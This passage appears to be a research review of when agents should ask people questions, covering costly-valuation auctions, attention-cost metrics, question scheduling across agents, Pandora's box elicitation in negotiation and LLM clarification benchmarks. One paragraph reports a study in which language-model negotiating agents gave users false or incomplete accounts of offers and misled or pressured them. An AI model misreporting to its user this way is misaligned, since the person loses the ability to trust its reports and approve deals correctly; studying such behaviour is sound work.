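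In Parkes' simulations with 30 bidders, values ran from 0 to 10, and each question cost 0.05 to answer and removed 70% of the remaining uncertainty. The ascending auction reached 96.1% efficiency and the sealed-bid auction 92.1%, although both averaged one question per bidder. Every bidder in the sealed-bid auction answered one question, while more than half of those in the ascending auction answered none and those with high values tended to answer more. When Parkes raised the cost to 0.5, a sealed-bid auction with 20 or more bidders could not ask everyone even one question, because answering it would cost a bidder more than they could expect to gain from taking part.

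Parkes limited the number of questions in auctions of ten items. Pinning down one value took nine questions, so all ten took 90. When each bidder's value for a bundle was the sum of its items' values, the ascending auction reached an efficient allocation with 31% of these questions when there were 5 bidders and 49% when there were 20. The sealed-bid auction needed nearly all of them.

These results compare sensible rules of thumb, because Parkes could not calculate the equilibrium strategies. In the ascending auction, for example, agents treat the current price as final when deciding whether to ask, so they may ask too early. Theory supports the results, however. Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *DS Auction Design for Deliberative Agents*, cite proofs that the second-price auction is the most efficient sealed-bid format when bidders must pay to learn their values, but strictly worse than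 an ascending auction.

The effort of thinking may also explain some habits of online bidders. Rasmusen (2006) suggests that people raise their limits during an auction because they have learned more about what the item is worth to them, and that rivals bid in the last moments to avoid prompting them to do so. If so, a proxy agent that waits until someone outbids its person before asking again may leave no time for an answer.

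### When working out a value is the expensive part

In Parkes' model, bidders put effort only into working out their own values. Larson and Sandholm (2001), in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, let bidders put effort into working out their rivals' values too, and find that bidders sometimes should.

Suppose Ann and Ben compete in a second-price auction. Ann's value is 60 with probability 75% and 20 otherwise, while Ben's is 50 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. Ann knows her value. Ben can work out his own at a cost of 2 or Ann's at a cost of 1. He can gain only if his value is 50 and hers is 20. This happens 7.5% of the time and earns him 30, so his average gain before costs is 2.25. If he works out his own value first, he always pays 2 and expects to keep 0.25. If he works out Ann's first, he pays 1, gives up if her value is 60, and pays 2 more to work out his own only if hers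 is 20. His average cost falls to 1.50, and he expects to keep 0.75.

Whether bidders study their rivals depends on whether the designer models effort with a price per step or a fixed budget. Larson and Sandholm report that bidders in second-price and English (ascending) auctions of a single item have no reason to study their rivals when computation is free up to a deadline. They may have a reason when each step costs money, because learning that a rival is unbeatable saves a bidder money only if he would otherwise have paid to work out his own value.

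Larson and Sandholm's 2004 paper asks whether better auction rules could remove this incentive. A revelation principle holds here as well, but in a form of little practical use. The bidders would hand over their algorithms, cost functions and data, and the auctioneer would solve everyone's route-planning problem. If the auctioneer instead asks only about values, exact or partial, no auction can guarantee all of the following:

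- The auctioneer doesn't do the bidders' thinking for them.
- No bidder has reason to work on a rival's value.
- No bidder has reason to send a report that rules out their true value.
- Each bidder's actions can affect the outcome.

The proof shows that every such auction fails in some cases, not that it fails in most. When a proxy agent does the research, studying the competition can also benefit the person it represents. An agent that first checks what similar items have sold for might learn that the person has no chance of winning, and so never need to ask what the item is worth to them.

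### A charge for unnecessary questions

Zhang and colleagues put a number on the effort that a whole conversation demands:

attention cost = the sum, over all questions, of (1 + reading effort + avoidability).

A language model scores each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. The question's cost is 1 + reading effort + avoidability, where reading effort is 1 − readability/20 and avoidability is 1 − value/10. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units, and the maximum is 3. A question gets a high value score only if it asks for something that matters to the task, that the person can supply, and that the agent can't find in the conversation or look up. For example, the agent has to ask for a size the shopper hasn't stated, but it can look up a price on the product page. Identity checks and other exchanges that company policy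 requires have no cost.

Zhang and colleagues' check with people gives some reason to keep the avoidability penalty, even though it looks like double counting because a useless question already fails to improve the outcome. Two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations that had equal numbers of questions but differed in attention cost by at least half a unit. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of their answers. Avoidability alone predicted the more tiring conversation 73.6% of the time, while reading effort alone did so about 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance, so unnecessary questions apparently tire people more than badly worded ones.

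The annotators, though, only read conversations between agents and simulated customers and answered no questions themselves. Their judgments support the ranking of conversations, but they don't show that a completely avoidable question is twice as burdensome as a necessary one. Zhang and colleagues chose equal weights before the study rather than fitting them to the answers. They also count a message with several questions as one question. Messages contained about two questions on average, and the formula penalises this only through the reading score, by at most one unit.

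One study tested how asking fewer questions would affect the results, using eight language models as agents in online shopping and in customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. The simulated customers gave details only when asked. With no limit on questions, the agents asked 2.84 per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 for task completion.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Points lost | Share of all points kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
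|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure because agents that asked no questions still earned about 35 points, more than 70% of the total.

### The break-even price of attention

Whether the saving justifies the loss depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues define a person's utility as the task reward minus λ times the attention cost, where λ is the reward that the person would give up to avoid one unit. For any two policies, there is a break-even price at which the person would be equally happy with either:

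break-even price = difference in reward / difference in attention cost.

Compared with a limit of three questions, unlimited asking gains 1.8 points for each extra unit of attention. The limit is therefore better only for people who would give up more than about 1.8 points to save a unit. If a perfectly completed task is worth $20, each point is worth 20 cents, and the break-even price is about 36 cents per unit. Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone whether avoiding a question was worth that much.

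By the same rounded averages, allowing one question adds about 5.7 points per unit of attention, allowing a second adds about 3.3, and allowing a third adds about 1.7. Someone who values a unit of attention at 4 points should therefore allow one question, and someone who values it at 2.5 points should allow two.

The right number of questions also depends on how well the agent asks them. With no limit on questions, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit of attention, while no other model gained more than 3.3. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When three points were deducted for each unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

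Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed limit on questions worked better than a rule that acts like a penalty on each question, under which the agent asks only if it expects the answer to make it sufficiently more certain of what the person wants. The rule did not reduce attention cost at all. With stricter thresholds, three GPT models asked less, but they earned 3 to 4 fewer points than models with a simple limit and the same attention cost. In theory a penalty should work better than a limit, because the agent can save its questions for the cases that need them. But this requires the agent to tell which questions are valuable, and among the questions that the original rule approved, its estimates of their value had no correlation with the judge's scores. A limit doesn't depend on such estimates. The result concerns one adaptation of the method, and a better estimator might reverse it.

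### Several agents sharing one person

When several agents work for the same person, answering one delays the others. Wang and colleagues model this with a group of tasks, each with its own agent and one missing piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working in the meantime. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

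Even with a single agent, asking fewer questions isn't always better. An agent with nothing else to do may search first, because it would otherwise waste time waiting for a reply. If it still has work to do, it can ask immediately and work while it waits. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person's chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has an extra unit of work, and asking at that higher rate is still the best policy overall.

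Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents have questions for one person, answering the highest-scoring question first is not always optimal. This holds for any score based only on a question's own urgency and the chance of finding its answer elsewhere. Their proof uses a small example in which the person is always available and one search settles whether the records contain the answer.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
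|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose there are only tasks A and B. If the person answers A first while B's agent searches, B has a 90% chance of waiting another period, at an expected cost of 0.90. If the person answers B first, A has a 25% chance of waiting, at an expected cost of 1.00. Answering A first also leads to more questions, which adds 0.065 in fees, but its total expected cost is still slightly lower.

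If we add C, which only the person can resolve, B should go first instead of A. Answering A first will probably leave both B and C in the queue, and the expected cost of waiting is 1.85. Answering B first gives A's agent time to search, which will probably leave only C, and the expected cost is 1.63. A score computed from each task alone can't produce both orders, because A and B would get the same scores with or without C.

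Finding the best policy exactly takes too long for large groups, since the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair, and computes

price of sharing = cost of the pair with one person − cost of each task with a person of its own.

It estimates the group's future cost by adding the single-task costs and the prices for all pairs. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. If two tasks have no other work and nothing left to search, the price is the lower delay cost multiplied by the average wait for the person. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the price is 1 × 2 = 2.

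The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. Once no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum. While searches can still succeed, the policy has no general guarantee, but a test can certify particular cases. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and never exceeded it by more than 1.87%. It cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most urgent task, and 29% less than searching once before asking.

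Most of that saving came from weighing searches against questions. A policy that weighed them separately for each task had a total cost only about 1% higher than the pairwise policy in these small groups. Accounting for the person the tasks share saved more in larger groups, with a 12% saving at 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents choose suppliers in groups of four tasks, with a script playing the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and search costs were high, the pairwise policy averaged 3.0 questions per group, compared with 4.0 for the version that ignored sharing, and its cost was 11% lower. That saving was close to the 9% the model predicted, though it varied widely across the ten groups.

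The agents in this model have accurate figures for how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available, and they never act on a guess. An agent that guessed, as Huang and colleagues' proxies did, and corrected its mistakes later might need the person less often than an agent following this model's optimal policy.

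## When should an agent that bargains for someone stop asking?

An agent that bargains for someone should stop asking when the expected improvement in the deal no longer justifies the effort of more questions. This improvement is harder to compute in a negotiation than in a shop because the agent doesn't know whether the other side would accept each possible deal, in addition to not knowing how much the person would like it.

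Suppose an agent is buying software for Alice, on a utility scale from 0 to 1 where going without is worth 0.2 to her. The agent may agree only to deals that she has valued. One possible deal is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to her. If the supplier is sure to accept it, asking Alice about it raises her expected utility by 0.32, before subtracting the burden of asking, because her answer has an 80% chance of being above 0.2 and is 0.4 above it on average when it is. If the supplier would accept only one time in ten, the gain is 0.032, because the other nine times Alice goes without, whatever she answered.

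### The index rule

Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, used a classic result from economics to decide which offer to ask about next and when to stop. Their agent starts with a prior for the utility of each possible offer and an estimate of the chance that the other side would accept it. Each question reveals the exact utility of one offer, and a penalty for each question is subtracted from the final result. The agent may send or accept only offers that the person has valued.

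In each round, the agent scores a known offer as follows:

value of sending = *pU* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Here *U* is the offer's utility to the person, *p* is the chance that the other side accepts it, and *a* is the aspiration level, the utility the agent expects from carrying on after a refusal. Calculating *a* exactly would mean reasoning through every possible continuation, so the designer sets it by a simple schedule that usually falls as the deadline approaches. If *a* is 0.5, an offer worth 0.9 with a 30% chance of acceptance scores 0.62, and an offer worth 0.6 with an 80% chance scores 0.58, so the agent sends the first. When *a* falls to 0.25, the scores become 0.445 and 0.53, and the agent sends the second, safer offer.

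The result from economics concerns a problem that Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, now usually called Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown size, and pays a fee to open one and see its prize. The searcher pays for every box opened but keeps only one prize, a feature that *The Gittins Index* (2025) picks out as very important. Weitzman gave each closed box an index *z*, which solves

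∫ (*x* − *z*) d*F*(*x*) = *c*, taken over all prizes *x* above *z*,

where *F* is the distribution of the prize and *c* is the fee. The left-hand side is the average amount by which the prize beats *z*, counting a smaller prize as no gain. A searcher who already has a prize of exactly *z* therefore neither gains nor loses, on average, by opening the box. The best policy is to open the box with the highest index, and to stop once the best prize found is larger than every remaining index.

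*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) repeats Weitzman's example. Box A contains 55 or 100 with equal probability and costs 15 to open. Box B contains 240 with probability 20%, is otherwise empty, and costs 20 to open. A has the larger average prize, 77.50 against 48, and the lower fee, but B has the higher index, 140 against 70. A searcher who starts with A should open B whatever A contains, and nets 75 on average after fees. Starting with B nets 78 on average, because a searcher who finds the 240 can stop without paying to open A.

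Baarslag and Gerding's agent treats each offer that the person hasn't valued as a closed box. Opening the box means asking the person about the offer, which takes effort, and reveals the value of sending it. Before each move, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the index of every offer the person hasn't valued, and the value of sending every offer they have.
2. If the highest index is above the best of these values, it asks about the offer with that index.
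3. It updates the best value after the answer and returns to the second step.
4. When no index is high enough, it stops asking and sends the best known offer. If the other side has already proposed that offer, sending it back counts as acceptance. If going without is best, the agent breaks off.

An answer about one offer doesn't change the index of any other, so the agent only has to sort the offers once, which is quick even for a long list. Reasoning through every possible sequence of questions and answers would be impractical even for a moderately long list.

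### Buying software for Alice

In Baarslag and Gerding's worked example, the supplier has proposed two deals, one risky and one safe, and Alice's agent could propose a new one. Each question lowers Alice's utility by 0.2. The negotiation is almost over, so the aspiration level equals the utility of 0.2 that Alice gets if there is no deal.

| Deal | Utility to Alice | Chance of acceptance | Value of sending | Index |
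|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |
| New | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.325 |

For the safe and new deals, every possible value is above the index, so the index is the average value minus the cost of the question. For the risky deal, the equation becomes (1 − *z*)²/2 = 0.2, which gives *z* of about 0.37. The risky and safe deals have the same average value, but the agent can accept the risky deal if the answer is good and turn it down if the answer is bad.

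The agent therefore asks about the risky deal first. If Alice values it above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise it asks about the new deal and proposes that deal whatever she answers, because proposing it is worth at least 0.5. It never asks about the safe deal. Alice answers 1.3 questions on average, and her expected utility is 0.353 after subtracting the utility she loses by answering, compared with 0.325 if the agent asked only about the new deal.

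But Alice would do better with an agent that asked her nothing. Without any questions, accepting the safe deal is worth 0.5 on average and proposing the new deal is worth 0.525. The most useful question, about the risky deal, would add only 0.113 to that, less than its cost. Baarslag and Gerding don't let their agent send offers the user hasn't valued, because one might be worse than no deal. In this example neither the safe deal nor the new one could be worse than no deal, so the rule leaves Alice 0.17 worse off without protecting her.

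Requiring a searcher to open a box before taking it keeps the mathematics simple. Fu, Li and Liu (2022) proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* that if the searcher may also take a box unopened, finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They also give a reasonably fast method that comes as close to the best result as the designer likes. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, even a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to open before taking and which to take unopened can secure at least 80% of the best expected result.

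### How the index rule did in simulations

Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible offers each, and ran each scenario ten times. The deadline was 10 or 100 rounds, going without a deal was worth 0.25, and the penalty for asking a question varied from 0 to 1. Each simulated opponent proposed offers at random from a fixed set it would accept.

They compared the index rule with an agent that asked about a random offer every round, one that asked about all ten, and one that asked about the offer with the highest average value after costs. A fourth agent used the same averages but also asked about every offer it received. All the agents decided what to send in the same way, so any difference came from their questions.

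The index rule did significantly better than the others when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, it matched the agent that asked about everything and came close to the theoretical limit set by an agent that knew which offers the opponent would accept. At a cost of about 0.65, its best course was to ask nothing and break off the negotiation, which gave a utility of 0.25. The longer deadline made little difference.

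These tests favored the rule in one respect, because the agent's beliefs were correct on average. The program drew every utility from the agent's own prior and made each offer acceptable with exactly the probability the agent assumed. The collapse at 0.65 also comes from the ban on unvalued offers. Utilities in these scenarios averaged 0.5, so an agent that accepted the opponent's first proposal without asking would have obtained about twice as much utility as one that broke off negotiations.

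### Planning a series of offers

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, dropped the ban. Their agent can send offers whose utility it only estimates, and it can ask any kind of question with a limited set of answers. It plans a whole series of offers up to the deadline, to be sent in turn until the other side accepts one. A plan's expected utility is

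the sum, over each offer *k* in the plan, of E[*u*ₖ] × *p*ₖ × (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ₋₁),

where E[*u*ₖ] is the average utility of the *k*th offer under the agent's current beliefs and *p*ₖ is the chance that the other side accepts it. The remaining factors are the chances that it refuses all the earlier offers. Baarslag and Kaisers call the sum "expected expected utility", since it averages over both the other side's replies and the person's possible preferences. Then

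value of information = average, over the possible answers, of the best plan's expected utility after the answer − the best plan's expected utility now.

The agent picks the question for which this exceeds the cost by most, and asks nothing if no question is worth its cost.

In their example, Alice's energy management system can offer a neighbour part of her battery now or some energy in 15 minutes. The later delivery is worth between 0.5 and 1 to her, with every value equally likely. The example doesn't give a value for the battery offer, so we assume it is 0.7. The agent has time to propose both and must only decide which to propose first. The later delivery is worth 0.75 on average, so without further information the agent proposes it first.

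The agent can ask whether the later delivery is worth more than 0.75 to Alice. A yes doesn't change the agent's plan, but a no lowers the delivery's average value to 0.625, so the agent should offer the battery first. That improves the result by 0.075 if the neighbour would accept both offers; otherwise the order doesn't matter. Half of the answers are no, so the question is worth 0.0375 times the chance that the neighbour would accept both. If the neighbour accepts each offer with probability 80%, the question is worth 0.024. At 20% it is worth only 0.0015, even though the agent would learn just as much about Alice.

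The agent needs the best plan for every possible answer to every question. With 36 possible deals and ten rounds, there are more than 250 million ways to choose the ten offers, but Baarslag and Kaisers prove that a greedy method finds the best plan without checking them all. It starts with the offer that would be best if the agent could send only one, then keeps adding whichever offer raises the plan's expected utility most. The agent sends the chosen offers in order of their average utility, highest first.

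For example, an offer worth 0.6 with an 80% chance of acceptance has an expected utility of 0.48 by itself. Adding an offer worth 0.5 with a 90% chance raises this to 0.57, but adding one worth 0.9 with a 30% chance raises it to 0.606. The greedy method therefore picks the 0.9 offer, and the agent sends it first, with the 0.6 offer as a fallback.

This proof covers the choice of a single question. As with Parkes' narrower price range, an agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. Suppose that each question must split the remaining range in half, that the battery offer is worth 0.6 to Alice, and that the neighbour would accept either offer. The first question, whether the later delivery is worth more than 0.75, is worth nothing by itself, because even after a no the later delivery is worth 0.625 on average, which is still more than the battery offer. But the agent could then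 ask whether it is worth more than 0.625, and a second no would lower the average to 0.5625, so the agent would choose the battery offer instead. This two-question plan is worth 0.009. If each question costs 0.002, the plan costs 0.003 on average, yet an agent that looks only one question ahead asks neither question.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested how much this matters by letting their agent ask repeatedly, choosing each question as if it were the last. They used three scenarios from an annual competition for negotiating programs: one about laptops, one about booking flights, and one called Fifty-fifty, in which whatever one side gained the other lost. The agent could make ten offers and began with no information about which deals its user preferred. It could choose from 258 questions, each asking whether a certain deal was worth more than a certain amount.

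Their agent did better at every cost than agents that asked a fixed number of questions, each chosen to split the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible. Those agents learned about the user's preferences in general, including preferences over deals that the other side would never accept. Their agent also did significantly better than asking nothing, as long as a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. When questions cost almost nothing, it asked many and came close to an agent with perfect knowledge of the user. The tests don't include an agent that plans several questions ahead, so they don't measure how much utility is lost by using the shortcut.

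### Choosing the threshold

In the two-step example, the agent had to split the range in half each time. If it could instead ask whether the later delivery is worth more than the battery offer's value of 0.6, that one question would be worth 0.01, slightly more than the two-step plan. Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, let the agent ask about any offer, using any threshold.

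They prove that a question about an offer is worth nothing if neither answer would move that offer to a different place in the plan. For each offer, the agent therefore considers every combination of where a yes might move it up to and where a no might move it down to, and finds the best threshold for each. If every utility in a range is equally likely, the same is true of the narrower range left after an answer, and the best threshold for each combination is at the peak of a simple curve. With the battery offer at 0.6, a threshold *x* between 0.5 and 0.7 makes the question worth (*x* − 0.5)(0.7 − *x*), which peaks at 0.6. Because that peak matches the battery offer, the best question is in effect a comparison query, "Would you rather have the later delivery or the battery deal?"

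Narrowing a range can also save the person effort, as it did in Parkes' auctions, but the index rule requires an exact utility for each offer the agent asks about.

They compared the methods in ten competition scenarios with between 11 and 1,001 possible deals, at costs from 0 to 0.1 per question. This time their agent's estimates of the opponent were wrong, because the agent didn't know that the opponent considered only the quarter of deals it valued most. Free choice of threshold earned more than the index rule, and the difference was significant except at costs below 0.01. It also earned more than a faster version of Baarslag and Kaisers' method at most costs, but the difference was significant only at costs below 0.035. Mohammad and Nakadai describe the gain in utility as small, especially in the realistic scenarios.

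In random scenarios, all the methods based on the value of information used more than a thousand times as much computing time per possible deal as the index rule. With only ten possible deals, every method except random questioning did about as well as an agent with full knowledge of the user. An approximate version of Mohammad and Nakadai's method took half as long as the exact one, with no detectable loss of utility.

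### When the assumptions fail

The index rule treats offers as unrelated, but offers in real negotiations often share terms. If Alice dislikes one contract because it runs for three years, she will probably dislike other three-year contracts too. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* explains that Weitzman's simple solution then fails, because what the searcher finds in one box can change which box is best to open next. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, show that a version of the rule still comes within a constant factor of the best fixed order of opening when the aim is to minimise the price paid plus the fees. A bargaining agent instead tries to maximise utility minus costs, and Beyhaghi and Cai report that no fast method can give such a guarantee for that aim. Baarslag and Kaisers' formula allows one answer to change beliefs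 about several offers, although their experiments treated each offer separately.

All three negotiation methods also need a prior. *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality* (2025) belongs to a line of research in which the searcher has to learn the boxes' distributions, often over many rounds. That could suit an agent that buys groceries every week, but not one negotiating the sale of a house.

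An agent doesn't need a prior if it guards against the worst case. Boutilier, Das and colleagues (2003), in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, consider a manager that divides a data centre's computing capacity among several programs. For each possible division, the manager calculates the most it could lose compared with any other division, given the answers so far. It picks the division with the smallest *maximum regret*, asks the programs about the amounts of capacity that matter most to the comparison, and stops when the regret is acceptable. In simulations with three and four programs, the regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions. But if a program has no use for less than some unknown amount of capacity, there are cases in which no finite number of questions brings the regret below half of what is at stake.

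The methods also assume that people answer truthfully and exactly. Truthfulness is a milder assumption here than in an auction, because the agent works for the person answering. Exactness is harder to defend. Baarslag and Gerding's agent treats an answer as certain and never asks about that offer again, so if Alice says a deal is worth 0.6 to her when it is really worth 0.1, the agent may accept it.

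Finally, the index rule adds up the costs of separate questions. Berger, Ezra and colleagues (2023), in *Pandora's Problem with Combinatorial Cost*, prove that a fixed order of opening boxes is still best if each box adds less to the total cost the more boxes the searcher has already opened. Related questions may fit this pattern, because the person has already thought about the subject. But finding the order, or even coming close to the best result, can take an impractical amount of computing. The result also doesn't cover the opposite pattern, where each question irritates the person more than the last.

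### Negotiations with many issues

A job contract might cover salary, leave, starting date, location and hours. With ten options for each, there are 100,000 possible contracts, so asking how much each issue matters makes more sense than asking about whole contracts. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* (Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, 2023) does this with comparison queries before the negotiation starts. It assumes that a contract's utility is a weighted sum over the issues, and that the agent knows the best and worst option for each.

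The agent first asks whether the person would rather have the best salary or the best leave, with the worst of everything else in either case. If they choose the salary, it matters more to them than leave, so the agent adds the best starting date to the leave option and asks again. Each time, it adds the best outcome on the next issue to the option the person just rejected. Every answer rules out exactly half of the remaining combinations of weights. This works for one question fewer than the number of issues, so with five issues, four answers leave one sixteenth of the combinations. Random questions, with redundant ones excluded, left at least as much uncertainty in 74% to 90% of simulated cases.

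Magra and colleagues didn't test whether their questions lead to better deals. Baarslag and Kaisers' results give some reason to doubt that they do, because there too the agents that split the possibilities evenly did worse than the one that considered what the other side would accept. But an agent that asks before it knows anything about the other side may have no better option.

A weighted sum is also too simple when the issues affect each other, as when a late starting date is acceptable only with a remote job. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, represent such preferences as a network in which linked issues affect each other's value. A mediator looks for a few issues that, once fixed, split the rest of the network into separate groups. It can then find the best choice for each group independently. If one issue joins two groups of ten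 yes-or-no issues, the number of combinations to check falls from about 2 million to 4,096.

With 50 yes-or-no issues and 50 links, the mediator needed an average of 60,669 value queries when a few issues had most of the links, and 806,912 when the links were random. It needed 4 to 5.5 times as many queries when it asked for comparisons instead of values. These totals are far below the roughly 10¹⁵ queries needed to check every contract, but no person would answer even 60,000.

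Computation could replace most of these queries, however. The mediator already knows which issues are linked, so it could ask each side to value the 50 single issues and the 50 linked pairs. Those 100 answers would determine that side's value for every contract, and the mediator could then search without asking anything more. Giving 100 exact answers is still a heavy burden, and the method fails if nobody knows in advance which issues affect each other.

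### When the person takes part in the bargaining

In all these models, an exchange affects the deal only by telling the agent what the person wants. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that exchanges with language-model agents also affect the deal in other ways. They ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight language models. In some negotiations, the agent received a full description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In others, it had to learn the preferences from a simulated user, whom it could consult throughout and who had to approve the final deal.

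Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, even though the agents without one had started with complete information. The gain was 7.0% when the user spoke only at the beginning, and it disappeared when the user gave no real answers. In another test with four of the models, the gain was 24.2% for agents that had both a user and the full description, and 24.0% for those that had to ask. The improvement therefore can't come simply from learning the preferences. Agents with a user bargained harder, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and conceded less at each step in most of the games.

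Pan and colleagues found no significant gain in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods and each had private values for them. A good agreement in those games depends on finding trades that suit both sides, so bargaining harder is not enough. Their analysis also doesn't weigh gains against the user's time, so it doesn't show when an agent should stop consulting.

The agents also gave users false or incomplete reports of the negotiation in 13% of runs, such as saying the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Pan and colleagues removed the final approval in the four-model test, the share of runs in which agents misled or wrongly pressured their users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, while most of the gain in earnings remained. A request for approval can protect the person from a bad deal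 only if the agent describes the deal and the alternatives correctly.

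## Do AI agents ask the questions that matter to the decision?

AI agents ask only slightly more often about facts that would change their decision than about facts that would not. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a set of planning tasks called Ask2Decide. Before submitting a plan, three of the four language models tested learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the facts that only sounded important. The fourth model asked hardly any questions.

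Baarslag and Kaisers' negotiating agent picked from 258 ready-made questions. An agent that works in ordinary language must notice that information is missing, think of a question whose answer could change its decision, and use the answer. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. "Book a table at the Crown" is ambiguous if the town has two pubs of that name, and an agent that looks them up will find both. "Plan this morning's deliveries" has only one meaning but omits that one driver must be back by ten. Nothing in the request shows that this information is missing, so a model can make an assumption instead and present the resulting plan confidently.

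Agents often go ahead when a request leaves out a detail they need. One task in *AM-Bench* (2026) was to create a storage bucket. When the instructions omitted a constraint, agents finished the job but violated that constraint in 49 of 60 runs, and they succeeded in none. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that research agents' answers often covered less of what the user needed when the request omitted or obscured a single key detail.

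*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked one in more than 5%.

Asking about the right requirement often did not help. When an agent in these tasks asked about an omitted requirement, the result met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when the agent received the original request. In a typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed. With the original request, the agent succeeded without asking anything.

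### Estimating what a question is worth

An agent can choose which question to ask by estimating each question's value of information, as Baarslag and Kaisers' agent did. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) get the probabilities needed for this estimate by prompting a language model.

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want or, in a medical case, to each illness the patient might have.
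2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each possible illness or wish, it predicts how the user would answer, which gives the chance of each answer.
4. It estimates the probabilities again as if the user had given each answer in turn.
5. From these figures the program computes each question's value of information. It asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by most, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

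Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 10 points, and the model assigns a 70% probability to appendicitis and 30% to constipation. Acting now would earn 7 points on average. The agent could first ask a question that the model gives a 69% chance of being answered yes. A yes would raise the probability of appendicitis to 91%, while a no would raise the probability of constipation to 77%. Acting after the answer would earn 8.7 points on average, so the question is worth 1.7 points. If a correct diagnosis earned only 1 point, the same question would be worth 0.17. If each question deducts 0.20 points, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold, such as 90%, would treat the two cases alike.

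Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, diagnose one of 15 illnesses for 10 points, predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer after seeing five earlier choices, or buy a product in a simulated online shop from a request with details removed. They compared the method with agents that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold.

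The largest gain was 1.36 points, in the animal and medical games with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined score covers ten animals and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 before deductions.

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Value-of-information agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
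| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

This comparison favors the baselines, because each used whichever of nine settings turned out best, while the new method needed no tuning. But the new method's advantage disappeared at the highest question cost, 0.20. The best policy there was to ask nothing, yet the agent kept asking and ended with a negative score. It would have stopped if its estimates had been accurate, so the model must have overestimated the value of its questions. The 1.36 lead is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same games, model and cost, a lead of only 0.26.

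The results for flights are more convincing. With GPT-4.1 and a question penalty of 0.01, the agent asked 1.49 questions on average and earned as much reward, before penalties, as an agent that always asked four. In the online shop, it only matched an agent that used the best confidence threshold.

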